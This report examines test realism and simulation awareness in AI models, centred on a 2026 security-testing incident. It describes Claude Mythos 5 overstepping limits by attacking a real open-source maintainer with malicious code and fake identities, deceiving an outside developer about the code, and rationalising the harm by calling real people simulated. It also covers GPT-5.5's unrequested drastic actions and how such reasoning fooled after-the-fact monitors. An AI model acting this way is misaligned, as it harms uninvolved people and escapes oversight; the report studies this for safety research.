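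In the first technique, the auditor writes several versions of each message. A copy of the model under test criticises them, the auditor revises them, and the copy picks the one that looks most like real use. The second technique, called DISH, runs the tested model inside real coding software, such as Claude Code or Codex, whereas the AI Security Institute's simulated workplace only imitated such software. The model then gets exactly the instructions and tool descriptions it would get in real use, but the auditor still makes up the tools' results.

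To measure realism, the researchers showed the model a test and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A score of 50% would mean the model couldn't tell them apart. The researchers tried the two techniques on different sets of scenarios, so their columns are not directly comparable.

| Model | Before and after criticism | Before and after real software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
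| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

In the coding scenarios, the two techniques worked better together than either did alone for every model. Criticism also made models mention testing less often, but real software alone did not, and only its gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant.

Making the scenarios more realistic changed how both models behaved, so a developer who had used only the original ones would have worried about the wrong behaviour in each. In the original scenarios, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. The revised scenarios put less pressure on the model and usually gave it a person to consult, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns with that person instead. Sonnet 4.6 became more willing to do harm, because the harmful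 request now came as part of routine work, whereas the original request had been blatant enough for it to refuse.

The revisions also tended to move a scenario away from what it was supposed to test. For GPT-5.5, the match between the scenario and its intended test fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also lets a model help write its own test, which a deceptive model could exploit, though Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this.

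Simulations of ordinary tasks weren't convincing either. When the researchers re-created 50 real coding tasks from their opening messages, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still picked out the real version more than 80% of the time, whichever single technique the researchers used. The AI Security Institute's models had mostly failed a similar test a few months earlier. Newer models may be better at telling the two apart, and capability certainly seems to matter. In a related experiment, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the tests more realistic than real conversations 66% of the time before any refinement. The much more capable Opus 4.7 did so 3% of the time before refinement and 11% after 11 rounds of criticism and revision.

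## A model that treated real people as simulated

Developers try to make tests realistic so that models won't recognise them as tests, but a model can also mistake reality for a simulation. In July 2026, during a security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past a real software developer whom it called a "persona" in its reasoning, meaning a character planted for the exercise. The model used this stated belief, which was false, to justify the attack. This is an example of simulation awareness, a model's belief, true or false, that the people, services or world it deals with are simulated.

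### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) regularly tests how well models can attack computer systems. In this exercise, a model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To measure the models' full capabilities, the institute gave them access to the real internet and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs by seven models. In ten of them, an agent acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. The institute catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

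In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods and failed. It then searched the public internet for software that the target network might use, and chose an open-source project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. It proposed a malicious change and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called it an innocent error and tried again. The maintainer refused the change, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

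UK AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, the instructions wrongly put part of the network out of bounds, so the task seemed impossible without breaking the rules. The institute also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary with models trained to behave well. But it adds that agents sometimes acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

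In August, the institute could not say how far Mythos 5 had understood that its target was real. The model's reasoning called people personas, but Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* also quotes it as concluding at one point, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine". The model continued its attack even after identifying GitHub, the public site where the maintainer kept the project, as real.

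### Adding evidence that the person was real

Researchers at the institute then tested whether better evidence would have stopped the model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, which depends on how agents handle long tasks. When the record of a task becomes too long for a model to process, the software replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and changed its contents.

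The researchers first replaced misleading words, such as "personas", with neutral ones, such as "people". They then made up to 16 further edits. Some removed or corrected details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a staged exercise. Others stated outright that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that the attack would have consequences for real people. The researchers ran nine versions, with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 of these edits, 25 times each. In each run, the model resumed the task for up to 50 turns while a simulator without internet access made up the results of its commands. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer.

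After about four edits, Mythos 5 became more likely than not to answer that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. If its true rate of continuing were p, the chance of this result would be p²⁵, which is below 5% when p is less than about 89%, so the true rate is probably at least that high.

The researchers then added a section that described the maintainer as a real outsider and told the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

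Järviniemi and colleagues find those three runs concerning, but the other 22 are also informative, because an order mostly worked where evidence had failed. One possible reason is that the edited summary still contained a ranked list of next steps, which included the attack. A model that follows its existing plan until somebody tells it to stop would behave much like this. The researchers also point out that such an order would often come from the user or the developer rather than appear in a summary, so the experiment may understate how well orders work.

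Anthropic ran similar experiments on the same incident. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays that began midway through the attack or later. In a separate test that added evidence that the developers were real, it stopped in 5%. XenoSpectrum adds that the model attacked less often if it recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once it had begun.

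Other models' actions also contradicted their answers. The institute compared seven models, and all of them consistently answered that the attack would harm a real person. Six, including two from OpenAI, often continued it anyway, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. When the institute asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models, all made by Anthropic, still showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. These comparisons are a little unfair to the other models, because each took over an attack that Mythos 5 had already planned and partly carried out.

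### Poor reasons for a convenient belief

When researchers asked models whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often answered that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers. In the most common kind, Mythos 5 took the project's instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot or a deliberate lure, even though many real programmers use such assistants.

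Some of the model's arguments were circular. It argued that no responsible designer would build an exercise around attacking a stranger, so this stranger had to be part of the exercise. In doing so, it assumed that the designers intended the attack. It also occasionally treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the world was artificial, although it was 2026. When independent sources agreed on the date, it counted that as evidence of a high-quality fake, so both inconsistencies and their absence would point to a simulation.

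All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them.

In the 25 runs with all 16 edits, the researchers questioned the model after every turn. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help it complete the task. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this change. An AI reviewer judged that what the model had seen since resuming was evidence against a connection with the exercise in 18 runs, evidence for one in one run, and neither in six.

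### A hundred invented challenges

The institute's second experiment tested whether models would start such an attack themselves. It used 100 invented security challenges, each with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. An AI auditor played the outside world, so nothing the models did had real effects. The researchers recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

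| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
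| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might attack if the attack were easier or if it were more capable. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low, since it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

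Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, while the institute cannot rule out that the newer models recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when asked afterwards, it said 45% of the time that testing alignment was at least part of the purpose. The newer models showed much more awareness that they might be in a test.

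For recognition alone to explain the improvement, it would have to be almost perfect. Suppose that Mythos 5.1 is as willing to attack as Mythos 5 when it suspects nothing, and never attacks when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests, then

(1 − r) × 60% = 0.3%,

which gives r = 99.5%. If it recognised only 90% of the tests, it would have attacked in about 6% of runs. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, at least in situations like these.

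Results also vary widely between tests. In Anthropic's own simulation of a different Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did the same about 30% of the time. That is a much smaller improvement than the institute found, and 30% is a high rate for models that almost never attacked in the other experiment.

### A mistake, biased reasoning or a habit

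The simplest explanation is that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake. People and services in a security exercise are usually fake, so a model has good reason to assume the ones it meets are too. Anthropic at first gave this explanation for three other incidents, disclosed on 30 July. In those, developers had told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it attacked real systems.

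In September, Anthropic withdrew the explanation after studying the incidents more closely. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems had installed it. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original's commands one at a time, without the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that they were looking at a real system. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish.

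An honest mistake would also have to be a very confident one. Suppose that completing the exercise is worth 1 to the model and that attacking an innocent person costs 99. If the chance that the target is real is p, attacking is worthwhile only when

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 99,

or when p is below 1%. A model that honestly thought there was one chance in 20 that the maintainer was real should have stopped. Mythos 5 continued even when its summary warned of consequences for real people, and when researchers separately questioned it about the same summary, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person.

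In another incident Anthropic studied, however, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because the names matched. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its behaviour was closer to a reckless mistake about permission. Mythos 5 could also respond to evidence. In Anthropic's replays of the software library incident, it stopped when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

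The second explanation is that the model's goal of finishing the task distorted its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, while Anthropic calls it biased reasoning. Most of the evidence supports this explanation. The invalid arguments all favoured continuing, they became more common as the attack went on, and copies of the model without a task reached more accurate conclusions.

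It's less clear that this reasoning caused the attack. According to Tech Times UK, the institute cautions that the model may only have been justifying what it was already doing. The experiment with 16 edits suggests that this happened at least some of the time, because correcting the belief did not change the behaviour. In the software library incident, Mythos 5 several times found signs that the internet was real and reasoned that its plan would succeed either way, so whether people were real seems to have made little difference to what it did.

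A third possibility is that the model learned in training to treat the people it meets during a task as props. In an environment where the people are fake, a model can do whatever finishes the task and earn the reward without hurting anyone. The rules "finish the task" and "finish the task unless it hurts somebody" then earn the same reward, just as reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand wall did in CoinRun. A model that had learned the first rule would look well behaved in the simulation but might hurt real people to finish a task.

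The institute could not test this, because it lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. It also proposes a related hypothesis, that training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish the task. Anthropic examined its training data and found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the reward did not directly encourage it. Adding more environments meant to teach good conduct reduced the biased reasoning.

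This is some evidence against the institute's hypothesis, but it is little evidence about whether a model has a habit of treating people as props. A model could pick up that habit without any biased reasoning, because the belief that nobody was real would usually have been correct in its training environments. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, have only one of them regularly meet people it had to treat as real, and compare how the two copies behaved towards a stranger.

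Whatever the cause, training had left Mythos 5 behaving worse than its answers suggested. MacDiarmid and colleagues similarly found that safety training improved a model's behaviour in conversation but not when it worked as an agent. Interviewing Mythos 5 about the maintainer would have given false reassurance about how it would act.

### A simulated study of a false belief

The institute ran all its follow-up experiments in simulations, because repeating the original conditions could have put more real people at risk. Mythos 5 was therefore right when it said the maintainer in these replays was not real. The researchers could judge only whether what it had seen justified that conclusion. In one version, they told models to investigate the maintainer before answering. Mythos 5 never concluded that the maintainer was real, while other models usually did. Järviniemi and colleagues admit that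 it is unclear what a reasonable investigator should have concluded in that version.

The researchers think this barely weakens their findings about Mythos 5, because only 9% of the replays showed the model considering whether its commands' results were simulated. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it suspected the simulation so often.

GPT-6 Astra remained in the experiment with 100 challenges, where its reasoning stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. Its attack rate is hard to interpret because at least 65% of its attacks came from runs in which it had stated that the results were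 fake. Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, and only 11% of runs lacked such a statement. Even if it attacked in every run without the statement, it must also have attacked in another 21% of runs where it had made the statement.

Astra may have attacked because it was sure, correctly, that nobody would get hurt. But its reasoning mentioned possible real-world harm in 99% of the runs in which it attacked, so it did not treat the matter as settled. The attacks also broke the rules of the exercise, even if the victims were imaginary.

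Models often contradict themselves about whether the services they use are real. Most of the eight stated that the services were real more often than they stated the opposite, and both claims often appeared in the same run. Mythos 5 took a website's security certificate as proof that the site was real in one excerpt, and dismissed the certificate as part of the fake in another. Soares expects a superintelligence to recognise reality by running checks that a simulator could not fake, but Mythos 5, which could run such a check, did not always accept the result.

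Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own replication. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the models' 30% rate means for real use.

The incident has probably also made future tests harder to interpret. Anthropic notes that the institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its security tests. This protects outsiders, but it also gives models in these tests more reason to assume that nothing they encounter is real.

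### When a model says that nothing is real

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat a model's misbehaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model first said that its world was simulated. Their reason is that models also say this when the world is real.

Their evidence comes partly from the incidents and partly from ordinary work, for which they cite a 0.76% rate of simulation awareness in OpenAI's internal use of its models. The figure comes from a section on replaying internal coding tasks in a September 2026 addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card, about a model called GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI found awareness of being tested at the same rate in the real tasks behind its Astra replays, so the two figures are probably the same measurement. If so, some of the 0.76% may be cases where the model suspected a test but did not believe that the people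 or files were fake. The figure is also a rate of statements, most of which presumably led to no harm.

Even a low rate matters, because real tasks vastly outnumber tests. Suppose that a model does 1,000 real tasks for every simulated one, and states that its world is simulated in 0.76% of the real tasks and 89% of the simulated ones. The share of these statements that come from real tasks is

(1,000 × 0.0076) / (1,000 × 0.0076 + 1 × 0.89) ≈ 90%.

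The model would be far more likely to make the statement in a simulation, but nine out of ten times that it did so, it would be wrong. A developer who excused harm whenever a model believed that nothing was real would mostly be excusing harm in situations that were at least partly real.

Such beliefs can also mislead monitors for misconduct. Anthropic checked whether new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event would have caught its own incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and that nobody was at risk. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the same kind of behaviour.

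The incident also bears on the plan to restrain an AI by making it suspect that its world is a test. Mythos 5 suspected that people outside its world had designed the exercise, and concluded that they wanted it to attack. Under the decision rule for nested simulations, that belief reduces the expected penalty for misbehaving in a test to zero or turns it into a reward, so the more an AI doubts that its world is real, the more reason it has to do harm. An AI that had already discovered nine worlds to be fake would have a much better reason to treat the people in the tenth as simulated than Mythos 5 had from a single security exercise.
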